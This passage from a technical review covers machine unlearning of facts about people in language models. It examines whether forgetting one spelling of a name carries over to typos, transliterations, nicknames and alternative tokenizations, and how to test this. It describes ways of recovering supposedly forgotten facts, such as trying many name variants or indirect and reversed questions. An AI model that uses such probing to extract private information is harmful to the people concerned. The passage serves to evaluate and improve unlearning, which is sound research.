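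The term "typo neurons" is somewhat misleading, because these neurons seem to matter for reading in general, as Tsuji and colleagues conclude. When the team switched them off in the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy fell from 86 to 73 per cent on misspelled definitions and from 100 to 84 per cent on clean ones. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect on either.

The team also found attention heads that respond to typos and spread their attention widely over the text. Models may therefore correct typos partly from context, and may still be doing so after the layers that assemble a correctly spelled word. Context could matter even more for names, which neither team tested. One wrong letter in a surname often gives another real surname, such as Hansen for Hanson, and only the rest of the text can show which person the user means. A question like "where was jorge delgdo born" provides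 little such context.

### Correct spelling, different tokens

Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks, with every word of the prompt in an alternative tokenization. All three were instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow requests. With randomly drawn tokenizations, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4 per cent of its normal score on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7 per cent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1 per cent. With every character as a separate token, the models kept 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 per cent respectively.

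Two of the benchmarks, WikidataQA and TriviaQA, consist of short factual questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Model | Canonical | Random | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikidataQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| WikidataQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6 | 66.2 | 60.6 |
| WikidataQA | OLMo 2 7B | 73.2 | 44.4 | 41.0 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.0 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
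| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| TriviaQA | OLMo 2 7B | 70.0 | 47.8 | 35.2 |

Qwen lost almost nothing on TriviaQA, while OLMo lost half its score when it received single characters. These losses come from splitting the whole question, and an odd split in the name alone might do less harm. Scores also fell across tasks as the tokenization became finer, so a model should handle Del|gado better than seven separate letters.

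Zheng and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B single words in alternative tokenizations and asked it to repeat them, which it did correctly in 92.0 per cent of cases. When they paired each alternatively tokenized word with a real misspelling of it and asked which of the two contained an error, the model chose correctly in only 55.8 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model therefore barely distinguishes an alternative tokenization from a typo, even though it usually recovers the right word.

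Models without instruction tuning repeated words almost as well (90.8 per cent), but they answered character-level prompts with garbled text, apparently because they imitated the supposed misspellings. A tester who looked only at the answers might wrongly conclude that such a model had not recognised a name.

### Misspelled names, capitals and accents

The largest test with real names uses Wikipedia redirects, which forward a reader from another form of a name to the right article. "Nicolas Sarközy", for example, leads to "Nicolas Sarkozy". Wikipedia's editors label many redirects by type, such as misspelling, birth name or pseudonym. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) combined 15,888 of these forms with 14,672 facts about people and other entities. They asked 13 models each question twice, once with the article's title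 and once with the redirect, and changed nothing else. A pair of answers counted as consistent if both were right or both were wrong.

Three broad groups emerged:

- **Spelling variants** were the most consistent. They include changes of capitals, accents and punctuation.
- **Typical errors** mostly came next. They include misspellings, wrong capitals and incorrect names such as "Christian Ronaldo".
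- **Alternative names and abbreviations** were the least consistent. They include birth names, pseudonyms, surnames alone and initials.

The pattern was much the same when Nishida and colleagues reworded the questions. No model was fully consistent in any group. Pythia 12B, for instance, gave "Cape Town" as the birthplace of both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee", but it correctly identified Stan Coveleski as a baseball player and then gave his occupation as actor when his name was misspelled "Covaleski".

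Nobody seems to have measured how well models recall facts about people whose names are typed entirely in lower case, so the evidence is only indirect. The data contain about 2,000 redirects with unusual capitals, but Nishida and colleagues count some as spelling variants and others as errors, and they don't report results for these redirects separately in either group. In the toy tokenizer, "delgado" shared no token with "Delgado", but people often type names in lower case, so a model's training data probably contain many such names.

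### The same name in another script

Writing a name in another script replaces every letter but keeps most of the sounds. If a model has learned which letters correspond between the scripts, it might work out the name from its new spelling.

Changing the script of a whole sentence can make little difference to a model's representation of it. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters, which correspond almost one-to-one, but the two versions of a sentence share no tokens. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared them with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden vector down into a small number of active features. Karne measured similarity as the number of features active in both sentences divided by the number active in at least one. It averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts, about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script, and 0.28 for unrelated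 sentences in two scripts. The similarity between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.65 in the largest.

Serbian is a favourable case, because both scripts are common in ordinary text. Thureck and Rüdian (2026), in *CyrillicQA*, tested English written phonetically in Cyrillic letters, which should be rare in training data. Darth Vader, for example, became "Дарт Вэидар". GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, answered 82.9 per cent of 790 questions correctly, compared with 91.1 per cent in normal spelling. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent, and the model's lead over guessing in Cyrillic was about four fifths of its lead in normal spelling. This well-known set of questions may have been in the model's training data. The context of a whole question may also have helped, and a name on its own provides less.

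For *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) collected 601 pairs of names belonging to the same person, such as a birth name and a stage name. They wrote each pair in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, then asked Qwen 2.5 7B whether the two names referred to the same person. With questions in English, the model's answer was yes for 56.3 per cent of the pairs in Latin letters but only 28.2 per cent of those in Devanagari. With questions in Marathi, the figures were 35.1 and 8.5 per cent. The answer was almost never yes for names of different people.

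The model answered "yes" too rarely, although it generally scored matching names higher than non-matching ones. Gopal and colleagues also looked at the margin between its scores for "yes" and "no". Adding one constant to this margin for all Marathi questions with Devanagari names raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs, from 52.5 to 87.9 per cent.

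Part of this ability may be simple string comparison. A classifier that used only the written names reached 93.3 per cent, because the names of different people usually look different. When Gopal and colleagues replaced many of the non-matching names with more similar ones, its score fell to 79.6 per cent. A probe on the model's hidden vectors still reached 90.8 per cent, so the vectors hold information beyond the measured string similarity. That information could include familiarity with certain spellings.

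They also gave the model each Devanagari name on its own and compared its hidden vector with those of 601 names in Latin letters. At layer 3, the closest vector belonged to the same name in about half the cases. This is the most direct evidence that a person's name can lead to similar vectors in two scripts, though at such an early layer the match may reflect the name's sound or spelling more than facts about the person. Matches were less common for names with more tokens, falling at layer 8 from 41.0 per cent for names with up to ten tokens to 16.8 per cent for those with 21 or more.

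Shorter sequences alone do not solve the problem. Automatic transliteration into Latin letters cut the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but did not reliably improve the answers. Replacing the Devanagari names with the usual Latin spellings did. The automatic spellings were often close, such as "imdira gamdhi" for Indira Gandhi. (The examples in the paper also lack capitals, which may have added to the difficulty.)

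This seems to conflict with the high consistency that Nishida and colleagues found for spelling variants. The reason may be that Wikipedia has redirects for spellings people actually use, so many of these are probably in a model's training data, whereas hardly anyone writes "imdira gamdhi". If so, the number of changed letters doesn't reliably predict whether a variant reaches the person. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Results in Devanagari were hardly better for people of Indian origin, whose names should be more common in that script, than for others (9.4 per cent against 8.3 with Marathi questions).

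Recall of facts also depends on how the name is written. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the answer between two languages, it recalled the fact in both languages less than 10 per cent of the time. Adding the subject's English name to a question in another language raised recall from 71 to 76 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 43 to 56 per cent in OLMo 2 13B, whose training data are mostly English. Recall rose most in languages with non-Latin scripts. Some of the earlier failures must therefore have come from the name rather than from a missing fact.

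The connection between scripts is also stronger in one direction. According to *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024), a fact that a model knows in Cyrillic-script languages has about a 40 to 60 per cent chance of being available in Latin-script languages, but the chance is only 10 to 20 per cent in the other direction. Even before unlearning, a model may therefore often fail to recall facts it learned from English pages when the question is in Russian. Both studies changed the language of the whole question and included many entities other than people.

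*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) points out that even a perfect transliteration can't determine whether two uses of the same name refer to the same person. If القذافي leads the model to "Gaddafi", the model still needs context to tell Muammar Gaddafi from his relatives.

### Why nicknames are different

Nicknames differ in how much of the original name they preserve. With "Pepe Batlle", a model can use the surname, and it may have learned from examples of many other people that Pepe is a nickname for José. A stage name may give no such clues. The French DJ David Guetta also records as "Jack Back", and a model can't connect the two names using only general knowledge of spelling or nicknames.

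A model may learn that David Guetta and Jack Back are the same man, and then retrieve facts about him from either name. Or it may learn about his work under each name separately and store two unlinked copies of the same fact. Both would produce correct answers, but in the second case changing one copy might leave the other intact.

One indication of how often the connection works comes from a test Nishida and colleagues ran on Pythia 12B before building their main data set. They used 14,489 pairs of questions, with an article's title in one version and a redirect in the other. Their results were as follows.

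| | Right with the redirect | Wrong with the redirect |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the title | 4,285 | 2,821 |
| Wrong with the title | 608 | 6,775 |

Pythia thus answered 7,106 questions correctly when they used the title, and about 60 per cent of these correctly when the redirect replaced it. The pairs mix all types of variant, so the rate for nicknames alone is probably lower. Some correct answers will also be guesses, because questions about a person's occupation or sport have only a few likely answers.

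In the main data set, initials were especially difficult, as when "NYT" replaced The New York Times. Longer forms of a name did better, perhaps because they contain more clues. When the question used Guetta's alias "Jack Back", Pythia called him an actor. For the Spanish footballer José García Castro, the nickname worked better. Pythia called him a baseball player under his full name but gave the right sport for "Pepillo II". The 608 pairs in the lower left of the table are of this kind. A model may therefore recall facts about a person better under a nickname than under the official name, which engineers might well choose as the canonical spelling.

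Asking the model which names belong together is an unreliable way to find such cases. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia questions like "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?", along with false versions. It accepted only 33.4 per cent of the true pairs and rejected 71.1 per cent of the false ones, barely better than guessing. For spelling variants it accepted 30.5 per cent of the true pairs, even though these variants had produced the most consistent answers to factual questions. Gopal and colleagues likewise found that Qwen's yes-or-no answers left out much of the information in its scores.

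The hidden vectors give a more favourable picture, at least in running text. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, took the vector at the last token of each mention of an entity and tested whether mentions of the same entity lie close together and apart from the others. Their score is 1 for perfect separation. They also measured how much the written forms differ. For two names, this is

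D = (number of letters to insert, delete or replace) / (length of the longer name).

"Jorge Delgado" and "jorge delgdo" differ by three changes in 13 characters, so D = 0.23. "Pepe Batlle" and "José Batlle y Ordóñez" differ by 14 changes in 21 characters, so D = 0.67.

Over the full range of D, the five models scored between 0.66 and 0.8, far higher than simple word vectors. In Llama 2-7B, the score rose from 0.3 at the input to 0.81 at layer 8, then fell in later layers. All models did clearly worse when D exceeded 0.8. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, Llama 2-7B scored only 0.5.

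These results don't isolate the name, because Sakata and colleagues had the model read each sentence twice and used the vector from the second mention, which could include information from the entire sentence. That suits a study of how models follow a text, but a user who asks only "Where was Pepe Batlle born?" gives the model much less context. D is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it treats a difference in capitalization like any other wrong letter. For example, D is 0.86 between "DELGADO" and "Delgado", which is higher than between "Pepe Batlle" and the former president's full name.

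### Does fame help?

If a model stored facts separately under each name, its accuracy with "Jack Back" should depend on how often that name occurs in the training data, not on mentions of "David Guetta". Nishida and colleagues tested this with models whose training data are public. For each entity, they counted mentions under any name (entity frequency) and mentions under one particular name (surface frequency).

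Entity frequency and surface frequency both predicted accuracy. In questions with redirects, Pythia 12B's accuracy had a correlation of 0.146 with entity frequency after controlling for surface frequency, and 0.064 with surface frequency after controlling for entity frequency. A model is therefore more likely to answer correctly under a variant if the person often appears in its training data under other names, which is hard to explain if the model stores facts separately for each name. In OLMo 2 32B, however, surface frequency had the stronger correlation, at 0.114 compared with 0.065 for entity frequency, with the same controls.

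The effects are small. A correlation of 0.146 explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Nishida and colleagues correlated frequency with accuracy, not consistency, so they did not directly test whether models answer more consistently across a famous person's names. Models learn more facts about famous people, which raises accuracy under every name. All the entities have Wikipedia articles, so the results may not hold for private people.

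Model size seems to help more clearly than a person's fame. Larger models handled typos better in tests by Tsuji and colleagues and had more similar features across scripts in Karne's tests. They also tended to be more consistent across names, though not in every model family. Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Today's leading models probably connect more variants with the right person, which would help users who misspell a name but also give unlearning more variants to cover.

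### The evidence for each kind of variant

| Kind of variant | Route to the person | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Assembly from the remaining letters, with help from context | About 40% of misspelled words matched at the best layer (Kaplan and colleagues); misspelled names less consistent than other spelling variants (Nishida and colleagues) | Good for words, moderate for names; no separate result for people |
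| Capitals and accents | Assembly from different tokens, or a familiar spelling | Among the most consistent variants (Nishida and colleagues) | Moderate; no study of lower-case personal names alone |
| Transliteration | Learned correspondence between letters, or a familiar form in the other script | About half of Devanagari names matched their Latin form at layer 3 (Gopal and colleagues) | Moderate; people's names, but mainly one model |
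| Fuller or shorter name | Shared words plus a learned link | Long forms more consistent than initials (Nishida and colleagues) | Moderate; people mixed with other entities |
| Nickname or stage name | A link learned from text | Alternative names and abbreviations least consistent (Nishida and colleagues) | Moderate for aliases in general, weak for nicknames: only 8 of the 601 pairs of Gopal and colleagues |
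| Alternative tokenization | Assembly from the same letters in other tokens | 73 to 93% of the normal score kept with random splits (Zheng and colleagues) | Strong for whole prompts; no separate test of personal names |

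## What should forgetting one spelling do to the others, and how is it tested?

Before unlearning, a model can recall at least some facts about a person from many variants of their name. Unlearning on the canonical spelling can block recall from the other variants only if it changes something they share with it. To answer "where was jorge delgdo born", a model has to process the tokens, assemble an entity representation, retrieve the fact and produce the name of the town. Unlearning could interfere with any of these steps, and the effect on the variants would depend on which step it changed.

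### Tokens, representations or answers

On the token account, unlearning trains the model to react to particular tokens. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares this to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears in its input. Here the triggers are tokens from the forgotten text. The knowledge stays in the weights, and the model also gives wrong answers to harmless questions that contain a trigger.

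Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, found errors of this kind after training Llama 3.2 3B to forget the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle accident of 1986. They asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but after five of the six unlearning methods it gave a wrong answer or gibberish. On a set of such questions, which use words from the topic in an unrelated sense, accuracy fell from 70 to 58 per cent with NPO and to 56 per cent with RMU. General knowledge scores fell by only one or two points with these methods, so most of the damage was specific to the words.

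On the representation account, unlearning changes the entity representation or what later layers read from it. Something like this idea motivated RMU and locate-then-edit methods. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) builds a method directly on it. The method takes the average difference between a model's activations on questions about one person and its activations on other questions as that person's direction in the vector space. It then shrinks the part of the hidden vector along this direction and trains the model to reproduce the resulting behaviour.

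A change at this level can affect either of the two steps that *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes: the lookup of facts, which adds a person's attributes to the hidden vector, and their later extraction for the answer. The paper argues that changing the lookup makes forgetting more robust. But several common methods for choosing which weights to edit, including the causal tracing behind many locate-then-edit methods, modified a larger share of the weights for extraction. A method based on a theory of where facts are stored can therefore still mostly change how the model extracts them.

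On the answer account, the model still identifies the person but no longer produces certain answers. *Position* (2026) argues that making particular outputs less likely, or training a model to refuse, should not count as unlearning, because the model may still be able to express the same knowledge in other words. An experiment in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 3B unlearn one wording of an unsafe reply. Whether another wording of the same reply also became less likely depended on the order of the model's earlier training, so the same algorithm can suppress a phrase with or without suppressing its content.

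Fine-tuning can also tie a change more to the answer than to the subject. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J to give a false answer about one subject, then asked the same question about similar subjects that shared the original, true answer. The model preferred the true answer for these neighbours in 83.0 per cent of cases before the change and 10.3 per cent afterwards. They were editing the model to give a new answer, but unlearning that simply suppresses a town's name could affect answers about everybody born there in the same way.

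The table shows what each account predicts in its pure form. "Jack Back" is an alias of the DJ David Guetta, and Cabo Delgado is a province of Mozambique.

| Test after unlearning | Token account | Representation account | Answer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo: "Delgdo" | Recall survives, because no token of "Delgado" is left | Forgetting carries over to the extent that the typo leads to the same representation | Forgotten |
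| Nickname or alias: "Jack Back" | Recall survives, because the names share no token | Forgotten if both names lead to one representation, otherwise recall survives | Forgotten |
| Alternative tokenization: "Delgado" as Del and gado | Recall survives | Mostly forgotten, if the early layers assemble the name correctly | Forgotten |
| Unrelated use of the letters: "Cabo Delgado" | Damaged | Intact, if its representation is different enough | Intact, unless the question has the same answer |

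Under the token account, forgetting should carry over to the misspelling "Delgadoo" but not to "Delgdo", although each contains one error. The toy tokenizer keeps the token Delgado in "Delgadoo" and loses it in "Delgdo". The first name complicates this, because "Jorge Delgdo" still contains the token "Jorge". If that token alone were enough to trigger the forgetting, the model would also fail on questions about other people called Jorge.

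No single test identifies the right explanation. If the model also forgets Guetta under "Jack Back", the cause could be either a representation shared by both names or suppression of the answers themselves. Questions about other people with the same birthplace or occupation would help distinguish the two, since only answer suppression predicts that the model will do worse on them.

A method's design doesn't show which account is right either. RMU redirects hidden vectors, which suggests the representation account, but its results on the Challenger disaster fit the token account better. When Peleg and colleagues used RMU to unlearn the disaster, the model revealed 4 per cent of the facts in response to questions that named the event, and 80 per cent after they added questions that left the name out, such as one about "the disaster of January 1986". If RMU had changed a representation that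 both kinds of question rely on, the second kind should have failed too. However, the model may use a separate route to retrieve the facts from a description.

A model's failure to name a person is also weak evidence that it has lost the underlying knowledge. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied small networks that detect features in their input. Some had suppressed one feature's output through a single additive term, the bias, and restoring the old bias brought the detection back. Mahmood and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama 3.1 8B after applying ReGLU, an unlearning method that works on hidden vectors. The model named the forgotten person in only 1.5 per cent of its answers, but the total probability of words associated with that person, over the first ten steps of each answer, was 13 times as high as before unlearning. They treat this as a sign that the method had obscured the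 knowledge without weakening it. However, they calculated the increase from output probabilities, which measure the internal representation only indirectly.

### How much of an edit reaches a variant

The representation account can be made quantitative for locate-then-edit methods. One such method, ROME, changes one matrix in the feed-forward block of one layer. Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, treat this matrix as a memory that maps a key to a value. At the last token of a name, the key is the vector of neuron activations inside the block, and the value is what the block adds to the hidden vector.

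The calculation uses these symbols:

- **W** is the matrix before the edit and **Ŵ** the matrix after it.
- **k\*** is the averaged key for the canonical spelling.
- **v\*** is the value that the engineers want the block to return for k\*, for example one that leads to "unknown".
- **K** is a matrix whose columns are keys from ordinary text, and **V** holds the values that belong to them.
- **C** = KKᵀ measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction of the key space. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column vector into a row (or transposes a matrix).
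- **k** is the key for a name variant.

The edit should return v\* for the canonical key and disturb everything else as little as possible. In symbols, it minimises ‖ŴK − V‖² under the condition Ŵk\* = v\*. The original matrix solves the same problem without the condition, so WC = VKᵀ. Adding the condition changes this to ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to find. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives

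Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Inserting this into the condition Ŵk\* = v\* gives

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Mathematicians call this a rank-one update, because the change to the matrix is one column vector times one row vector. Its effect on a variant follows when the edited matrix receives the variant's key:

Ŵk − Wk = f(k) · (v\* − Wk\*), with f(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The bracket v\* − Wk\* is the full change made for the canonical spelling, whose key has f = 1. The edit shifts every variant in the same direction, by a fraction f(k) of that change.

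Two dimensions are enough to show how the fraction behaves. Let

C = diag(4, 1) and k\* = (1, 1),

which means that ordinary text uses the first direction four times as strongly as the second. Then C⁻¹ = diag(¼, 1), and the denominator is ¼ + 1 = 1.25. A variant with the key (1, 0) receives 0.25 / 1.25 = 20 per cent of the edit, and one with the key (0, 1) receives 1 / 1.25 = 80 per cent.

The model gives the old answer as long as that answer scores higher than the best alternative. Suppose this lead, the answer margin, starts at 3 points for every form of the name, and the full edit lowers it by 5. If a fraction f of the edit's effect reaches a variant, that variant's margin becomes 3 − 5f, so the model stops giving the old answer only if f exceeds 60 per cent.

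| Form of the name | Key | Cosine similarity to k\* | Share of the edit | Margin after the edit | Old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical spelling | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 100% | −2 | Forgotten |
| Variant A | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 20% | +2 | Still given |
| Variant B | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 80% | −1 | Forgotten |

The two variants are equally similar to the canonical key by the usual measure, but because of C⁻¹, the model forgets the answer under only one of them. Variant A overlaps with k\* in a direction that is common in ordinary text, where a large change would disturb many other facts, so the formula gives this overlap little weight. This suggests that most of the edit will reach a misspelled name if its key retains something specific to Delgado, but very little will if the key encodes only that a person's name is present.

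The fraction can also be negative or exceed 100 per cent. The key (1, −1) would receive −60 per cent of the edit, which would raise its margin to +6 and make the old answer more secure.

Gradient ascent has a simpler counterpart. One small step on the same matrix, for one occurrence of the name, also changes it by a column times a row, but without C⁻¹. The fraction becomes

(k\*ᵀk) / (k\*ᵀk\*),

which is 50 per cent for both variants. Real training takes many steps and changes other layers too, including those that assemble the name, so this gives only a rough idea of what gradient ascent does.

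### Where the formula stops

These are predictions from the formula. The fraction is exact for the output of the one edited matrix if the variant's key is known. Applying it to the answer margin also assumes that the later layers respond linearly, so that a fifth of the change has a fifth of the effect, but those layers are not linear. *SUIT* (2025) reports that most later methods divide the edit among several layers. A variant then has a different key and a different fraction in each layer.

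Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured the fraction in Llama 2-7B, which they call normalised whitened similarity. It was mostly below 0.4 for reworded names, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". With the toy threshold of 60 per cent, ROME would have been expected to fail for nearly all of them, but the model gave the new answer for 61 per cent. The fraction was also mostly below 0.4 when they shuffled the tokens of the name, but the edit succeeded for only 13 per cent.

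Part of the explanation may be that real edits overshoot. Yan and colleagues found that the values after an edit were much larger than before. In the toy example, if an edit lowered the canonical margin by 15 instead of 5, only 20 per cent of its strength would need to reach a variant. But a stronger edit also has more effect on unrelated names with similar keys. This can damage knowledge that should have stayed, which is called over-forgetting. For "Michael Jordan", the closest unrelated key they found was at the end of a passage about Kobe Bryant, another basketball player. The overshoot doesn't explain why reworded and shuffled names fared so differently, so we can't predict from the fraction alone which variants an edit will cover.

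The toy example also assumed the same initial margin for every form of the name. If the model barely recalls the birthplace under variant A, with a margin of +0.5, then 20 per cent of the edit lowers the margin to −0.5 and the model no longer gives the answer. Forgetting then appears to have carried over well, although there was little recall to remove.

### Recall before and after

A fair test therefore needs two measurements for each form of the name. Let A(v) be the share of questions that the model answers correctly when they use the form v. The ratio

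R(v) = A(v) after unlearning / A(v) before unlearning

gives the part of the recall that has survived. The tester then compares it with the same ratio for the canonical spelling. Here is an example with invented numbers for 100 questions.

| Form of the name | Correct before | Correct after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical spelling | 90 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Typo | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Nickname | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

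Residual recall is the number of correct answers that remain after unlearning. It is almost the same for the nickname as for the canonical spelling, at 10 and 9. But the nickname, like the typo, kept half of its original correct answers, while the canonical spelling kept a tenth. Residual recall still matters to the person concerned, since 30 correct answers reveal more than 10. The ratio of correct answers after unlearning to those before measures how well the forgetting carried over.

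Baser and colleagues applied MEMIT, a multi-layer successor to ROME, to facts about real authors in Llama 3. After the edit, the model gave its old answer on 43.8 per cent of alternative tokenizations. They call this share the bypass rate, although "recovery rate" is a plainer name. Before the edit, the model had given the old answer on only 70.1 per cent, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.62 and the edit removed 38 per cent of the recall. Assuming that the model had started at 100 per cent would overstate the loss as 56 per cent.

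The ratio can exceed 1. Mahmood and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on people it was meant to forget, using indirect probes that included aliases, descriptions and other languages. Its answers revealed information about them in 63.9 per cent of cases before unlearning and 74.6 per cent after SimNPO, a variant of NPO. The second figure alone would not show that leakage had increased.

Model-editing researchers already correct for what the model would have done without the edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) divides the rise in the new answer's probability by the largest rise possible. However, its generalisation test rewords the question but always keeps the exact wording of the subject, so an edit could get a perfect generalisation score without being tested on any other form of the name.

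The choice of questions can also bias the ratio. Testers often keep only facts that the model recalls under the canonical spelling, which would exclude cases like the 608 questions that Pythia 12B answered correctly when given a Wikipedia redirect but not when given the article's title. A fair test should include such facts.

The ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before it can mislead in two ways. If a question has only two plausible answers, guessing gives 50 per cent, so a fall from 70 to 60 per cent halves the model's lead over guessing from 20 points to 10, though the ratio of 0.86 makes the fall look minor. When accuracy before unlearning is very low, the ratio is mostly noise. If the model answered two questions correctly under a nickname before unlearning and one afterwards, a ratio of 0.5 means very little, so a report should always give the counts.

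Answers also have spelling variants. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which tests models that process both images and text, counts a fact as recovered if the response contains the expected answer word for word, ignoring capitalization, spacing and some punctuation. This method is easy to reproduce, but a model that answered "Saragossa" instead of "Zaragoza" would seem to have forgotten the town. Peleg and colleagues use another language model to judge the answers, which can catch such cases but may introduce other errors.

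### One attempt or many

The average over variants describes what happens when a user makes a typo, since that user usually tries only one spelling. Someone who wants to find out what a model still knows can try twenty, and that situation is described by the worst case, which counts a fact as forgotten only if no variant reveals it.

The worst case can never be better than the average, and it is usually much worse. If each of ten variants reveals a fact with a probability of 10 per cent, and the variants succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one reveals it is

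1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent.

Variants of one name are probably not independent, because a fact that survives under one typo is more likely to survive under another. The true figure would then lie between 10 and 65 per cent.

Peleg and colleagues show how large the difference can be, though for questions about an event rather than names. They tested 25 facts about the Challenger disaster using 15 versions of each question. After NPO, the model revealed 16 per cent of the facts when asked directly, but 96 per cent across all question types, including reversed questions that state the fact and ask for the event. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) likewise found that the original questions in RWKU, a benchmark about well-known people, greatly overestimated forgetting compared with a worst-case test over paraphrases.

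More attempts also raise the score of a model that has forgotten nothing. A worst-case comparison is therefore fair only if the tester makes the same number of attempts before and after unlearning, and the same number for the canonical spelling. A tester who tries ten typos should also try ten rewordings of a question about "Jorge Delgado". The test variants should also differ from any that the engineers used in training. Peleg and colleagues had different language models write the training and test questions, so that a familiar style couldn't improve a method's score.

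Each kind of name variant needs a separate result, because a combined score would hide where the forgetting fails. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) similarly recommends testing the same fact through different "access paths", such as paraphrases, translations and other scripts. In its experiments, the model unlearned facts in one language and then answered questions about them in several, and the apparent success depended on the language of the questions. Each typo also needs a correctly spelled counterpart with the same number of tokens, like the control definitions of Tsuji and colleagues.

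### Namesakes and a model that never knew

A method that makes the model refuse every question will achieve a ratio of 0 for all variants. Several control questions are needed to rule this out:

- **Namesakes and shared words.** Questions about another Jorge Delgado, or about Cabo Delgado, show whether the model reacts to the letters. For José Batlle y Ordóñez, the other presidents called Batlle would serve the same purpose.
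- **People with the same answer.** Questions about others born in the same town show whether unlearning has suppressed the town's name.
- **The same variants for other people.** If unlearning has made the model worse at reading misspelled names in general, recall under "Delgdo" will fall for that reason alone. Misspelled names of people it should remember will reveal this.

The control questions should use the same wording as the test questions. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) edited facts with AlphaEdit, another locate-then-edit method, then asked about unrelated facts. The model's most likely answer changed in 56.6 per cent of cases when the question was worded like the edited one, and in 49.3 per cent when it was not. Controls with different wording would thus make an edit look somewhat more precise than it is.

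The last control is a model trained without the documents about the person. It will still answer some questions correctly. For example, it might guess from the name "Jorge Delgado" alone that he was born in a Spanish-speaking country. If it gets 8 of 100 questions right, then 9 right answers from the unlearned model under the canonical spelling indicate nearly complete forgetting, but 30 under a typo do not. *Position* treats this retrained model as the proper reference for unlearning, and notes that it may still give some of the forgotten answers if other documents contain the same information.

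Retraining a large model for every deletion request is far too expensive. Researchers can avoid this by inventing people, as the benchmark TOFU does with fictitious authors. They train a model on the invented biographies, unlearn some of them, and compare the result with a copy trained without those biographies. But an invented author has no history of misspellings and nicknames on the web. Unless the researchers write such variants into the biographies, the model can connect them with the author only through their spelling, so the test is poor evidence of how unlearning would affect someone like Pepe Batlle.

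## Does forgetting carry over to nicknames and other names for the same person?

Researchers have hardly studied whether forgetting carries over to other names for the same person. One small experiment suggests that it carries over to nicknames almost completely, and another suggests that it barely does. Neither team measured everything needed to interpret its result. Work on model editing, which replaces a fact with a new one, gives some reason to expect carry-over, at least for names the model already connects with the person.

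### Nine people with an alias

The most direct test comes from Liu and colleagues, who built a benchmark called Wikipedia Person Unlearning to evaluate their name-replacement method. It contains 100 people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 2,000 views a month. They left out celebrities because facts about celebrities appear in so many documents that removing those facts would damage the model.

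Each person's Wikipedia page was the training text for unlearning. GPT-4 wrote up to 20 questions per page, each containing the person's full name. Liu and colleagues put these questions to the chat version of Llama 2-7B without showing it the page, and kept the ones it answered correctly. They required at least four of these per person, which left 476 questions in total. One is about the post Wilhelm Wattenbach held in Berlin, and the correct answer is professor of history.

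Their score for forgetting, unlearning efficacy, combines two measures. The first uses ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. The second is a privacy rating by GPT-4, which judges how much correct information an answer gives away. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the efficacy is their harmonic mean,

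E = 2ab / (a + b), with a = 1 − ROUGE and b = privacy rating,

multiplied by 100. A model that always gives the correct answer scores 0, and a model that reveals nothing scores 100.

For the alias test, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to suggest other names for the 100 people, then checked the suggestions by hand. This left nine people, including José Batlle y Ordóñez, with the alias "Pepe Batlle". They replaced the full name in each question with the alias and scored the unlearned models again.

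| Method | Efficacy, full name | Efficacy, alias | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 90.13 | 89.72 | −0.41 |
| NPO | 77.29 | 77.63 | +0.34 |
| Distilled refusal | 85.63 | 82.83 | −2.80 |
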